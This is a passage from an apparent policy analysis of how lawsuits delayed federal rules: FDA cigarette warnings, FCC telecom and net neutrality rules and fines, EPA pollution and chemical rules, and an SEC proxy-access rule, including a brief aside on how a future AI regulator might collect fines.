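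Even so, the FDA could have avoided this risk. During the comment period, Philip Morris told the agency that thirteen warnings would be very hard to print in equal numbers and asked for "either 12 or 9". It did not say that more than nine would be illegal, but nine was the number Congress had chosen. A rule with the nine original sentences and the new style of picture would not have faced the objection that has now blocked the warnings in Texas.

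The new aim also weakened the FDA's case against postponing the rule. Willett noted that the FDA had disclaimed any effect on smoking rates, and he concluded that a delay would do no concrete harm to public health. The companies, however, faced the unrecoverable cost of redesigning their packs. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Califf, 2026) reports that the FDA put the cost of compliance at $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion over ten years, depending on the discount rate. The FDA had no estimate of the lives the rule would save.

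The FDA's research gave the companies one more ground for challenging the rule. The agency had published hundreds of pages of study reports but not the raw data. Philip Morris obtained the data during its Georgia suit and found that the 1984 warning about carbon monoxide scored higher for "new information" than four of the FDA's replacements. The published results didn't show this because the FDA had compared its warnings with the average of the old ones. Wood rejected every other argument against the rule and accepted that the FDA might have reached the same decision after hearing this one, but she cancelled the rule because the companies had lost the chance to raise it. The FDA appealed, and the case was still pending at the Eleventh Circuit when the Fifth Circuit ruled in August 2026.

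### One ground at a time

The companies raised their argument about the number of warnings from the start. In April 2020, less than a month after the rule was published, they challenged it on speech grounds, under the Act and under the Administrative Procedure Act. The courts took up the speech claim first. Barker ruled only on that claim in 2022, although judges usually avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. On appeal, both sides asked the Fifth Circuit to decide the remaining claims too. Smith declined because the trial judge had not considered them and they took up only 11 of the 157 pages of briefs.

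The case took much longer because Barker did not decide every claim in December 2022. If he had, a single appeal could have settled them all by March 2024. The Fifth Circuit ruled on the number of warnings 29 months after that, and it was reviewing only a temporary order. Its ruling left the other objections open, including whether the FDA may rewrite the text of the warnings at all, which Barker thinks it probably may not. The delay was partly the companies' choice. After losing on speech, they asked for another postponement, while the FDA asked for a final ruling. Barker granted the postponement, so the appeal was about that instead.

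The companies also gained from suing separately. Philip Morris first sued in Washington. The court there dismissed its case after the other companies won in Texas, according to ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the Texas case, Philip Morris sued again in southern Georgia with a local distributor and the state's convenience store association. (Vaping companies have also brought in local retailers to reach a court they prefer.) The FDA now has to win in both the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, on different questions, before it can enforce the rule.

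R.J. Reynolds has litigated in three appeals courts, and each time the companies argued that the Act's own warning provisions violate the First Amendment. A court can refuse to let a party reargue an issue it has already lost. Smith noted with some surprise that the FDA had never raised this defence. The defence would not have ended the case, because the 2020 rule was new, but it might have removed one of the claims.

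### Counting the months

The delay began on 22 September 2012, when the 39 months Congress had allowed ran out. By 5 December 2026 it had lasted just over 170 months. The table divides that time by who could have ended the delay.

| Period | Why packs had no new warnings | Whose delay | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to June 2021 | The FDA was replacing the cancelled rule, including 15 months' notice to companies | Agency | 105 |
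| June 2021 to March 2024 | Postponements, then a cancellation that the Fifth Circuit reversed | Court block | 33 |
| March 2024 to January 2025 | The FDA gave companies more time | Agency | 10 |
| January 2025 to December 2026 | A new postponement, then the Georgia cancellation as well | Court block | 23 |
| Any period | A new administration dropped the rule, or lawmakers refused to fund it | Politics | 0 |

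On this count the FDA caused about two-thirds of the delay and court blocks caused one-third. The 2012 ruling added nothing to the court's share, because the D.C. Circuit cancelled the rule a month before it was due to take effect. The 33 months include four that the FDA agreed to. The Federal Register's *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2022) lists the ten postponements. Both sides requested the first, of 120 days, in the spring of 2020, and nearly all the others were for 90 days. Together they delayed the rule's start by more than two years before Barker had ruled on any claim.

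Some months of the delay could be attributed either to the lawsuit or to the FDA. After the Fifth Circuit upheld the warnings in 2024, the FDA announced that it would not enforce them until December 2025, according to the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight. The lawsuit indirectly caused this grace period, because companies had not prepared while the courts kept the rule from applying. But eleven of the last 23 months fall within the grace period, and the FDA would not have been enforcing the rule then even without a court order.

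The largest uncertainty is how much of the 105 months to attribute to the lawsuit and how much to the FDA. The FDA would not have needed to replace the 2011 rule if the companies had not won their suit. If the replacement had taken as long after the August 2012 ruling as Congress first allowed, 24 months to write a rule and 15 months' notice, the new warnings would have appeared in November 2015. It is therefore fair to attribute about 38 of the 105 months to the lawsuit and the other 67 to the agency's slowness. On this count, which is more generous to the FDA, lawsuits caused about 94 months of the delay, or 55 percent, and the agency about 77.

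The share could also shrink. If the final ruling is that the FDA had no power to require eleven warnings, the agency's drafting will be to blame for the 56 months the warnings have been blocked since 2021. If its final loss is instead over the undisclosed data, those months would be harder to classify, because the FDA could publish the data, take comments and issue the same warnings again.

The record gives no basis for attributing any months of the delay to politics. The first Trump administration issued the 2020 rule, the Biden administration defended it, and the second Trump administration appealed both rulings against it in 2025. Reluctance to confront the industry may have contributed to the seven years without a proposal, but those years fell under presidents of both parties, and an outsider cannot distinguish reluctance from slow research.

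Robert Califf, who twice ran the FDA, gives the industry more of the blame. He says the companies fought the 2020 rule "tooth and nail" and benefited from a system that lets rich corporations look for sympathetic courts. He believes the delay may cost thousands of lives, and notes that 140 countries already require picture warnings. His criticism of the choice of court is reasonable. But the health groups sued the FDA during his first term, which began in 2016, because it had still not proposed a rule.

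### The Reynolds memo

The best-known evidence that a tobacco company used litigation to wear out its opponents is a 1988 memo by J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds. Jordan explained that the company had won a group of smokers' cases by taking an aggressive approach to depositions and pre-trial disclosure, which made the cases very expensive for the smokers' lawyers, especially those who worked alone. Borrowing a line from General Patton, he wrote that Reynolds had won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. A federal judge in New Jersey quoted the memo in 1993, when a law firm asked to drop a smoker's case because it could no longer afford it.

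The memo is strong evidence of a deliberate strategy, because a company lawyer described it privately to colleagues. But it concerned injured smokers, whose lawyers usually paid the costs themselves and recovered them only if they won. The FDA's tobacco centre, by contrast, has a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a company that challenges a rule can demand few depositions. Nothing in the history of the warnings suggests that the FDA ran out of money. Tobacco companies may have come closer to this strategy abroad, where Philip Morris brought arbitration claims against Australia and Uruguay over their packaging laws.

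The tobacco companies' arguments in the warning cases were good enough to persuade several judges, so the companies did not have to wear down their opponents. Packs with the old warnings stayed on sale while the courts considered the arguments.

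## Telephone and internet networks: the same rule litigated again and again

Until the 1990s most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company, because states gave the carrier in each area a monopoly. Congress set out to end these monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Few new companies could afford to run a second set of wires to every house, so the Act made the existing carriers, known as incumbents, share theirs. A new company, or entrant, could connect its own equipment to the incumbent's network, buy the incumbent's service wholesale and resell it, or lease parts of the network. Congress left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts incumbents had to lease. The FCC needed four attempts and nine years to write a list that held up in court.

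An incumbent can gain from fighting such a rule even if it loses. An entrant has to tell lenders what its leased lines will cost before it can raise money, and while the case runs it can only guess. Meanwhile, the incumbent keeps customers who might have left. If it loses, it starts leasing on the terms it should have offered years earlier but keeps the profits it made before then.

### The fight over prices

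The FCC issued its first rules on 8 August 1996, six months after the Act took effect. The rules required state regulators to base lease prices on the cost of an imaginary network built with the most efficient technology available. Incumbents had paid more than that for their real networks, so they argued that they would be subsidizing their rivals. Incumbents also disliked the "pick and choose" rule, which let an entrant combine the best terms from several of an incumbent's contracts.

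Within three weeks, two incumbents had asked the FCC to suspend the rules, according to an FCC notice (1996). In *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), the Eighth Circuit suspended only the price rules and the pick-and-choose rule. The judges thought Congress had probably left prices to the states, and that incumbents would otherwise lose money they could never recover. They accepted that entrants would have to bargain without the FCC's prices as leverage, but expected them to renegotiate if the rules survived. That was optimistic, since an entrant relying on borrowed money might fail before then.

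The Eighth Circuit cancelled the price rules in 1997. The Supreme Court held 5–3 in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999) that the FCC did have the power to set a pricing method. By then the price rules had been out of force for about 28 months. All of that time counts as court delay because the Court later upheld the method itself. The harm varied by state, because state regulators went on setting prices. According to the Eighth Circuit, Iowa's own price was well below the FCC's default price and Florida's was well above it.

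The incumbents had objected to the pricing method itself from the start, but the Eighth Circuit did not need to rule on that objection in 1997. It did so in 2000 and struck the method down. The Supreme Court reversed the Eighth Circuit again in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), so the same price rules reached the Court twice, as the tobacco warnings reached the Fifth Circuit twice. The method stayed in use during the second appeal, which made that round much less valuable to the incumbents.

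### The fight over the list

The FCC did worse on the list of parts. The Act required it to consider whether an entrant's ability to offer service would be "impaired" without a part, but did not define the word. In 1996 the FCC decided that any increase in an entrant's costs or decrease in quality was enough. Justice Scalia objected that a company whose annual profit falls from 100 to 99 percent of its investment can still provide the service. The FCC had also ignored whether entrants could get the part elsewhere. Only one of the eight participating justices would have kept the list.

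Under the FCC's second definition, the lack of a part had to "materially" diminish an entrant's ability to compete. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* on 24 May 2002, eleven days after the FCC had won on prices. The judges objected that the FCC had applied nearly the whole list everywhere, including markets where entrants already had their own equipment. They also objected that the FCC had not properly considered competition from cable when it made its "line sharing" rule, which let a rival sell internet access over the high frequencies of an incumbent's telephone wire.

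Entrants could still lease most parts while the FCC wrote a new list, and the number of lines they leased kept rising. The trade-press commentary *Washington, DC Appeals Court aids incumbents* (Lightwave) therefore exaggerated when it called the pricing method "legal but useless for now".

In 2003 the FCC asked instead whether barriers would probably make entry uneconomic. To meet the demand for local detail, it told state regulators to judge, market by market, whether entrants serving households and small businesses needed to lease switches, the machines that route calls. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) that the Act gave this decision to the FCC, which could not pass it to the states. The FCC had created a new legal defect while fixing an old one, as the FDA did with its second set of cigarette warnings.

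The Bush administration decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the 2004 ruling. In February 2005 the FCC issued narrower rules that ended the leasing of switches to serve households and small businesses. A group of entrants challenged those rules and lost in 2006.

| Part of the FCC's rules | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Method for setting lease prices | The FCC won in 2002, after 28 months in which the rules did not apply |
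| Pick and choose | The FCC won in 1999, then dropped the rule itself in 2004 |
| Leasing parts already joined together | The FCC won in 1999 |
| Leasing ordinary copper lines to homes | Entrants kept it |
| Line sharing | Incumbents won in 2002 |
| Leasing switches to serve households | Incumbents won in 2004 |
| Leasing new fibre lines to homes | The FCC mostly exempted them in 2003, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2004 |

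The incumbents gained by delaying a lawful rule through their suits over prices, and by weakening a rule that judges repeatedly found too broad through their suits over the list. The D.C. Circuit had a serious economic reason for its objection, since incumbents and their rivals both have less incentive to build anything new if rivals can lease whatever an incumbent builds. The court also acknowledged in 2002 that the FCC's task was extraordinarily complex and that Congress had not specified what kind or degree of impairment it meant.

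### What happened to the entrants

Entrants served about 18 percent of the country's local lines by the end of 2004, but many of the companies founded to take advantage of the Act had failed by then. The worst wave of bankruptcies came in 2000 and 2001, when investors stopped lending to telecommunications firms.

Much of the evidence on those failures points to the entrants' business plans. Winstar and Teligent, which reached customers mainly by their own radio links and so depended less on leased lines, also went bankrupt in 2001. Entrants crowded into the same places, partly because state regulators kept business prices high to pay for cheap household service. By 1999 at least three competitors were carrying traffic between telephone exchanges in 47 of the 50 largest areas. *Who Thinks about the Competition?* (2011), by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao, found that more experienced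 and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. Its estimates of managers' ability also helped predict which firms would succeed.

Incumbents' resistance also mattered. The Act barred the regional Bell companies, the largest incumbents, from selling long-distance service to their own local customers until they had opened their networks. GTE, another large incumbent, faced no such bar. In *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* (2001), Federico Mini compared how the Bells and GTE treated the same entrant, AT&T. The Bells reached agreements faster, litigated less and offered better prices than GTE, and entrants won more business in their territory. This is useful for drafting rules because companies under the same duty resisted it less when they had something to gain from complying.

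The clearest effect of the litigation was to help end competition for households over leased switches, though I would not blame it for most of the 2001 bankruptcies. In July 2004, weeks after the government gave up on an appeal, AT&T announced that it would stop seeking household customers. SBC, one of the Bell companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, so the AT&T that later fought the FCC over fines is largely a former incumbent.

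### Net neutrality: courts and elections

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it or charging websites for priority. Congress had specifically required the leasing duty but not net neutrality, so the FCC had to fit net neutrality into the 1996 Act's two categories. A provider of a "telecommunications service" must serve everyone on fair terms, as a telephone company does, while a provider of an "information service" is largely free of such duties.

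| FCC decision | When it applied | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 order against Comcast for slowing file-sharing | 2008 to 2010 | A court: in *Comcast* (2010) the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had no authority for it |
| 2010 rules | November 2011 to January 2014 | A court: in *Verizon* (2014) the D.C. Circuit struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination |
| 2015 rules | June 2015 to June 2018 | An election: a new FCC majority repealed them |
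| 2024 rules | Never | A court: the Sixth Circuit suspended them in summer 2024 and cancelled them in January 2025 |

Courts thus ended three of the four decisions, and a change of administration ended one. This count slightly overstates the courts' importance. The Sixth Circuit ruled 18 days before Donald Trump returned to office, and Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to chair the FCC, had voted against the 2024 rules. The agency would almost certainly have repealed them anyway, so the litigation probably accounts for months without net neutrality and the election for years. Politics also explains much of the gap before 2024, because the Senate left Biden's FCC evenly split between the parties until September 2023.

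The FCC could have avoided the 2014 loss. The judges accepted that the agency had some power over broadband, but the FCC had classified broadband as an information service and then imposed telephone-style duties on it. In 2015 the FCC changed the classification, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rules in *USTA* (2016). In *Mozilla* (2019), the same court upheld most of the repeal of those rules, which rested on the opposite classification. At the time, judges deferred to agencies on unclear statutes, so each administration could win with its own reading.

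After the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband is an information service. Its ruling stops a future FCC from switching the classification back, unless the Supreme Court disagrees or Congress changes the law. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal.

The requirement that providers publish how they manage their traffic fared much better than the other rules. The D.C. Circuit left it in place when striking down the other 2010 rules, and a version of it survived the 2017 repeal.

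### California's own law

California passed a net neutrality law in September 2018, to take effect in January 2019. The Justice Department sued within hours and industry associations within days, arguing that federal law overrode the state law. California agreed not to enforce it while the courts considered the federal repeal, so at first the law was on hold without a court order.

*Mozilla* helped California by striking down the FCC's attempt to forbid all such state laws. The Biden administration dropped the federal suit in February 2021, a judge refused the industry's request for an injunction later that month, and the law took effect in March, nearly 27 months late. The Ninth Circuit upheld that refusal in January 2022, reasoning that the FCC could not stop a state from imposing these duties after giving up its own authority to impose them. The associations withdrew their suit that May.

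The industry's success in Washington had therefore weakened its case in California. The state law also affected customers elsewhere, because AT&T ended a nationwide programme that exempted certain video services from data limits, saying it could not run it for only some states.

New York had a harder time. A federal judge blocked its 2021 law on cheap broadband for poor households four days before it was due to take effect. The Second Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2024, and the law took effect in January 2025, three and a half years late. Both states won on similar legal arguments, but only California's law was in force during the appeal. A state can fill the gap left by a weak federal regulator, though Congress could still override the state's law.

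### Fines that a company may ignore

Carriers have also fought FCC fines. News reports in 2018 revealed that outsiders could misuse the customer location data that mobile carriers sold. One Missouri sheriff got access by uploading irrelevant papers in place of the required warrant or similar authority. The FCC proposed fines in 2020 and imposed them in 2024: about $80 million on T-Mobile, $57 million on AT&T, $47 million on Verizon and $12 million on Sprint. The carriers paid, then argued in court that the FCC could not fine them without a jury trial, which the Seventh Amendment guarantees in many civil cases. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument against the SEC in 2024. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's fine, while two other appeals courts sided with the FCC.

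The FCC won *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) in the Supreme Court by eight votes to one, but on grounds that make its fines easier to resist. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an FCC order does not violate the right to a jury because it creates no duty to pay. A company that ignores the order owes no interest or late penalty, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning to a jury, which does not have to defer to the FCC's findings.

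The carriers lost the case, but the ruling confirmed a right that few companies had known they had. Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that the orders had told the carriers to pay within 30 days, and that the government called the orders non-binding only after it had collected over $100 million. When the carriers paid, no carrier had ever had a jury trial in such a case. The majority did not decide whether the carriers can get their money back.

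The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. It cites a brief that counted at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures. Some companies will still pay, because a trial is expensive and being publicly accused of breaking the law can hurt business. But the Justice Department may decline to sue, and a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), calls the department's decision the "practical gateway to enforcement". If the carriers had refused to pay in 2024, the government could have waited until 2029 to sue, eleven years after the news reports.

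A federal AI regulator would face a similar choice. If it could collect fines for itself without a jury, companies would challenge that power in court, as they did the SEC's. If it copied the FCC's procedure, an administration friendly to the industry could let fines lapse by never suing to collect them. Congress could reduce the second risk by allowing the agency to bring its own cases, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so state regulators have more freedom, although many state constitutions contain their own jury right.

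## Pollution rules: what changes when a court blocks a rule before deciding on it

Pollution rules often require equipment that takes years to order and install, so companies have to start spending long before the deadline. Unless a court blocks the rule before deciding on it, many companies will have finished the work by the time they learn whether the rule was lawful, and winning then helps them much less. Opponents challenge about three-quarters of the EPA's major rules, so there are many examples of both blocked and unblocked rules.

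### Asbestos: a loss the EPA never repaired

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the EPA to ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", provided it chose the "least burdensome" way to control the risk. The agency made asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, its test case. It announced its plans in 1979 and banned most asbestos products in July 1989, after reviewing more than a hundred studies and compiling a 45,000-page record. Industry lawsuits did not cause the ten-year wait, because companies cannot challenge a rule until the agency finishes it. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history based on the agency's archives, describes a long dispute with the White House budget office over whether the EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos. Ten years was slow even for the EPA, whose most expensive rules took almost four years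 on average, according to a study cited in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation, and had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. It had counted avoided deaths only up to 2000, then relied on the uncounted later ones to justify costs of up to $76 million per life saved by banning asbestos pipe. It had also revealed one of its methods for estimating exposure only after the public hearings closed, a mistake similar to the FDA's failure to publish its data on cigarette warnings. The court left in place the bans on new uses of asbestos and on a few felt and paper products.

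Rothschild thinks the EPA could have answered the main criticism with information it already had. Its staff objected to putting a money value on lives. If they had valued the 202 deaths in their own estimate, the benefits would have come to about $330 million against costs of about $450 million, and counting more of the people exposed would have closed the gap. Rothschild also faults the judges for giving weight to industry claims that substitutes were dangerous, after the EPA had examined and rejected those claims. The judges wrote that a ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A former EPA general counsel called this an impossible burden.

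The EPA did not try again to ban a chemical already on the market under that part of the Act until after Congress amended it in 2016. The judges had only sent the ban back for more work, though many people blamed their ruling for the gap. Internal documents and interviews that Rothschild found suggest that the agency dropped the ban mainly for political reasons. Most of the 25 years between the ruling and the reform therefore count as agency or political delay. Still, a widespread belief that the courts had made the law useless gave officials a good excuse not to act.

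That belief also affected the reform. Democrats in Congress made it their priority to stop the EPA from weighing costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. In return, they let federal rules override more state ones, which the chemical industry wanted because states had by then passed more than 1,100 laws on chemicals. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement. If Rothschild is right, the Democrats gave up state powers partly to remove a cost test that the EPA could have met.

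In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies were known to import. Chemical industry groups sued to narrow the ban, while a union and several health groups sued to widen it, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the Fifth Circuit. No court blocked the rule while the cases were pending. By May 2026 the industry groups had dropped one of their three claims because companies were already complying with the requirement it concerned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

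On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos rule in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them. The industry groups' opening brief named no affected member. Olin, a chlorine manufacturer that could probably have shown an injury, had already withdrawn. Gelman notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

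The ban survived because its opponents' paperwork was poor, and the judges never examined the EPA's reasons for it. Two months earlier, other judges of the same court had cancelled the agency's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. That rule, made under the same reformed Act, banned 40 of 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

### Mercury: most plants complied before the EPA lost

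In February 2012 the EPA published limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Plants had until April 2015 to comply, and many got an extra year. States and companies sued, but no court blocked the rule, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2014. On 29 June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost when it first decided whether to regulate these plants. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cost nearly $10 billion a year.

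The ruling changed very little at the plants. The next day an EPA official wrote that most of them were already complying or well on their way. The challengers then asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the rule. The EPA and its allies asked the judges to leave it in force while the agency fixed it, citing evidence of the industry's progress (brief from the Environmental Defense Fund and others, 2016). The court agreed. Twenty states then asked the Supreme Court to suspend the rule, and Chief Justice Roberts refused in March 2016. The EPA finished its new finding on costs the next month.

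The challengers could fairly complain that they had won in the highest court, yet power companies could not recover what they had spent complying with a rule that the EPA had adopted unlawfully. In the EPA's defence, it could correct its mistake in ten months, and it had estimated that the rule's total health benefits were several times its cost, mostly because the equipment used to comply also removes soot.

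Complying also made the industry less willing to fight the rule. According to a 2016 post on Legal Planet, utilities had generally accepted the rule but the coal industry had not. In 2018, when the first Trump administration was reconsidering the rule's legal basis, the utilities' main trade association asked it to keep the limits because utilities had already paid for the equipment. In February 2026, the second Trump administration repealed the stricter limits set in 2024 but kept the 2012 limits.

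### How the mercury case led to the Clean Power Plan stay

The Clean Power Plan, which the EPA published in October 2015, was meant to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32 percent below its 2005 level by 2030. The EPA set a target for each state by assuming that utilities would shift some of their generation from coal to gas and renewables. The first reductions were due in 2022. On 21 January 2016 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the plan and scheduled a hearing for June.

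The challengers went to the Supreme Court within days and opened with the mercury rule. In the *Application by 29 States and State Agencies for Immediate Stay*, West Virginia, Texas and the other states argued that the EPA had made companies spend billions complying with that rule before the justices could review it, then used their compliance to keep it in force. They quoted the EPA official's post as proof.

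The argument persuaded Roberts, whose memos to the other justices appeared ten years later in The New York Times' *Read the Supreme Court's Shadow Papers* (2026). He expected no Supreme Court decision on the plan before 2018. The EPA had projected in its own modeling that coal production for power plants would fall by 2 percent in 2016, years before any deadline, because utilities had to plan ahead. He also quoted EPA head Gina McCarthy, who had told the BBC that the agency was "baking" the plan into the system. Roberts wrote that without a stay, the plan would become "functionally irreversible" before the Court could review it.

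Justice Breyer replied that no company had to act for six years and that the challengers could return to the Court if they lost in the D.C. Circuit. Justice Kagan added that states could easily get an extension until 2018 to submit their plans. She thought it unprecedented for the Court to block a rule before an appeals court had reviewed it. On 9 February 2016 the justices voted 5–4 to grant the stay, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons.

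Scholars still disagree about how unusual that was. *The NYT and the 'Shadow Papers'* (Goldsmith, 2026) says the Court had often decided important matters in unexplained interim orders, but that shutting down a presidential programme this way was new. *The Non-Scandalous Clean Power Plan Memos* (Baude, 2026) finds nothing particularly scandalous in the memos. The more practical lesson for an agency is that officials who boasted that their rules could not be undone gave the challengers their best evidence of irreparable harm.

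The plan never took effect. The full D.C. Circuit heard the case in September 2016 but had not ruled when Donald Trump took office, and it then paused the case at the new administration's request. The EPA repealed the plan in 2019. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held 6–3, under the major questions doctrine, that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to base emissions limits on shifting electricity generation away from coal.

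On a strict count, the stay caused no delay, because no plant would have had to cut emissions before 2022, and that year the Court found the plan unlawful. But without the stay, the case might have gone differently. Justice Scalia, one of the five who voted for the stay, died four days later. If the D.C. Circuit had upheld the plan in 2016, the eight remaining justices might have split 4–4, which would have left that ruling standing. The Trump administration could still have repealed the plan, but *West Virginia* might never have limited what later administrations could do.

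### Power plants met the plan's goal anyway

The industry reached the plan's national goal without the plan. Power plants' carbon dioxide emissions were already about a fifth below the 2005 level in 2015. They were about a third below it by 2019, which met the goal eleven years early, and about 40 percent below it by 2023. When the EPA repealed the plan, it concluded that the plan would probably have made no difference.

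Cheap natural gas caused much of the drop in power plants' carbon emissions, along with falling prices for wind and solar power and federal tax credits. The mercury rule, which no court had blocked, also helped to meet the goal of the Clean Power Plan after the Supreme Court blocked that plan. Some owners had closed old coal plants when the mercury rule's deadline arrived in 2015 instead of paying for new equipment.

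This makes the stay look less harmful to the climate, but it also weakens the case for granting it. Roberts had cited estimates that the plan could cost up to $480 billion, which he thought were probably on the high side. If the industry was going to reach the goal anyway, complying would have cost far less. But nobody could be sure of this in 2016, and the national total doesn't show whether each state would have met its own target. The plan would also have stopped emissions from rising again later, which market forces alone may not do.

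### Ohio v. EPA: a block over a missing explanation

The Supreme Court went further in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from causing unhealthy air in states downwind. In 2023 the EPA rejected many states' plans for ozone, or smog, and imposed its own plan on 23 of them. Some states challenged the rejections in regional appeals courts. Those courts blocked the rejections for twelve states, so the EPA's plan could apply to only eleven. Ohio, other states and several companies then argued that the EPA had not explained why the same limits made sense for so few states.

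The justices voted 5–4 to suspend the plan for the challengers, agreeing that this argument would probably succeed. The EPA had set its limits at the point where extra spending by plants would bring little further improvement downwind. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that this point might move when states dropped out, and that the EPA had not properly answered comments raising the problem. Justice Barrett, in dissent, doubted that anyone had clearly raised it. She also thought the number of states probably did not matter, because the EPA had relied largely on nationwide figures for the cost and effectiveness of equipment.

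Challengers had therefore used partial wins in several courts to create the defect that led the Court to block the rest of the plan. The Court also treated the harms on each side as roughly equal, so its decision on the block depended on who was likely to win the case. The EPA thus gained little from arguing that a block would hurt the public, the argument that had saved the Navy's sonar training in *Winter*.

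The EPA published the missing explanation in December 2024, less than six months after the ruling, but the stay remained in place. In March 2025 the new administration announced that it would reconsider the plan. The stay clearly caused about nine months of delay. After that, the administration would probably have kept the plan from applying whatever the courts did.

### Blocked and unblocked rules compared

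| EPA rule | While the case ran | How the case ended | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury limits, 2012 | In force | The EPA lost, then repaired the rule | Yes |
| Clean Power Plan, 2015 | Blocked after less than four months | The EPA lost in 2022 | No |
| Ozone plan, 2023 | In force in some states for about a year, then blocked | The EPA began reconsidering it before any final ruling | No |
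| Asbestos ban, 2024 | In force | The court dismissed the challenges | Yes |
| Methylene chloride rule, 2024 | In force | The EPA lost and the court cancelled the rule | No |
| Power-plant carbon limits, 2024 | In force, with no limits for existing plants until 2030 | The EPA repealed most of them before any ruling | Mostly not |

Neither of the blocked rules is in force today, but that does not prove that the blocks caused them to fail. Judges tend to block rules they think are unlawful, and these rules would have done worse than average anyway. The mercury rule and the Clean Power Plan also had different faults. The EPA could correct the mercury rule's failure to consider cost, but it could not give itself the power that the Clean Power Plan needed and Congress had withheld.

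The table gives stronger evidence about companies' conduct. Where a rule was in force and its deadline came before the ruling, as with mercury and asbestos, companies complied and some lost interest in the case. But a court can still cancel a rule after it takes effect, as it did with the methylene chloride rule after two years.

The Supreme Court refused to block the 2024 carbon limits in October of that year. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers would probably win on some points but would not have to start work on compliance until June 2025. The Court had blocked the Clean Power Plan in 2016 despite its distant deadline, but this time a distant deadline helped the rule. It also meant that existing plants had made few irreversible changes when a new administration took office. By contrast, the mercury rule gave plants three years to comply, so most of the equipment was in place before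 a hostile administration arrived.

### Repeal is not court delay

On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of the 2024 carbon limits. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), the repeal covers all the requirements for existing plants. It also removes the standards based on carbon capture (equipment that traps carbon dioxide for storage underground) for new gas plants that run most of the time and for coal plants that undergo large modifications. The agency also proposed repealing every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power plants, but as of late 2026 some standards for new plants remain.

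No court had blocked the 2024 limits, and the D.C. Circuit had paused the case against them at the new administration's request. Existing plants would not have had to meet any limit before 2030, so if they miss that date, the cause will be politics rather than court delay.

An administration that dislikes a rule normally has to repeal it through the same public process that created it. In November 2025, the Trump administration instead asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel a 2024 soot standard after the judges had already heard the case. The court refused and upheld the standard in June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*), so court review protected the rule from the agency that was supposed to defend it.

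Lawsuits may also undo the power-plant repeal. *EPA Emissions Repeal Reshapes Power Rules* (Jones, 2026) reports that states and cities were preparing or bringing challenges by October. Even if they win, the 2024 limits may not return. After the D.C. Circuit struck down the repeal of the Clean Power Plan in January 2021, the Biden administration asked the court not to revive the plan because it wanted to write a new rule.

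## Finance: new grounds of attack and a choice of court

Twenty years after the EPA lost its asbestos ban in court over a poor comparison of costs and benefits, the SEC, the financial markets regulator, lost a rule for the same reason. Trade associations have since made such suits routine in finance. They rely on American law, which lets judges examine how an agency weighed a rule's costs and benefits and often lets challengers choose the court.

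### The proxy-access rule

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but few attend the meeting, so most vote on a ballot that the company sends them. The company usually lists only its own candidates. A shareholder who backs someone else has to print and mail separate ballots. In August 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 to make companies include some rival candidates. Congress had expressly given it the power to do so a month earlier. The nominating shareholders had to have held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years, and they could fill no more than a quarter of the board.

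The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued in September. The SEC suspended the rule within a week, and it never took effect.

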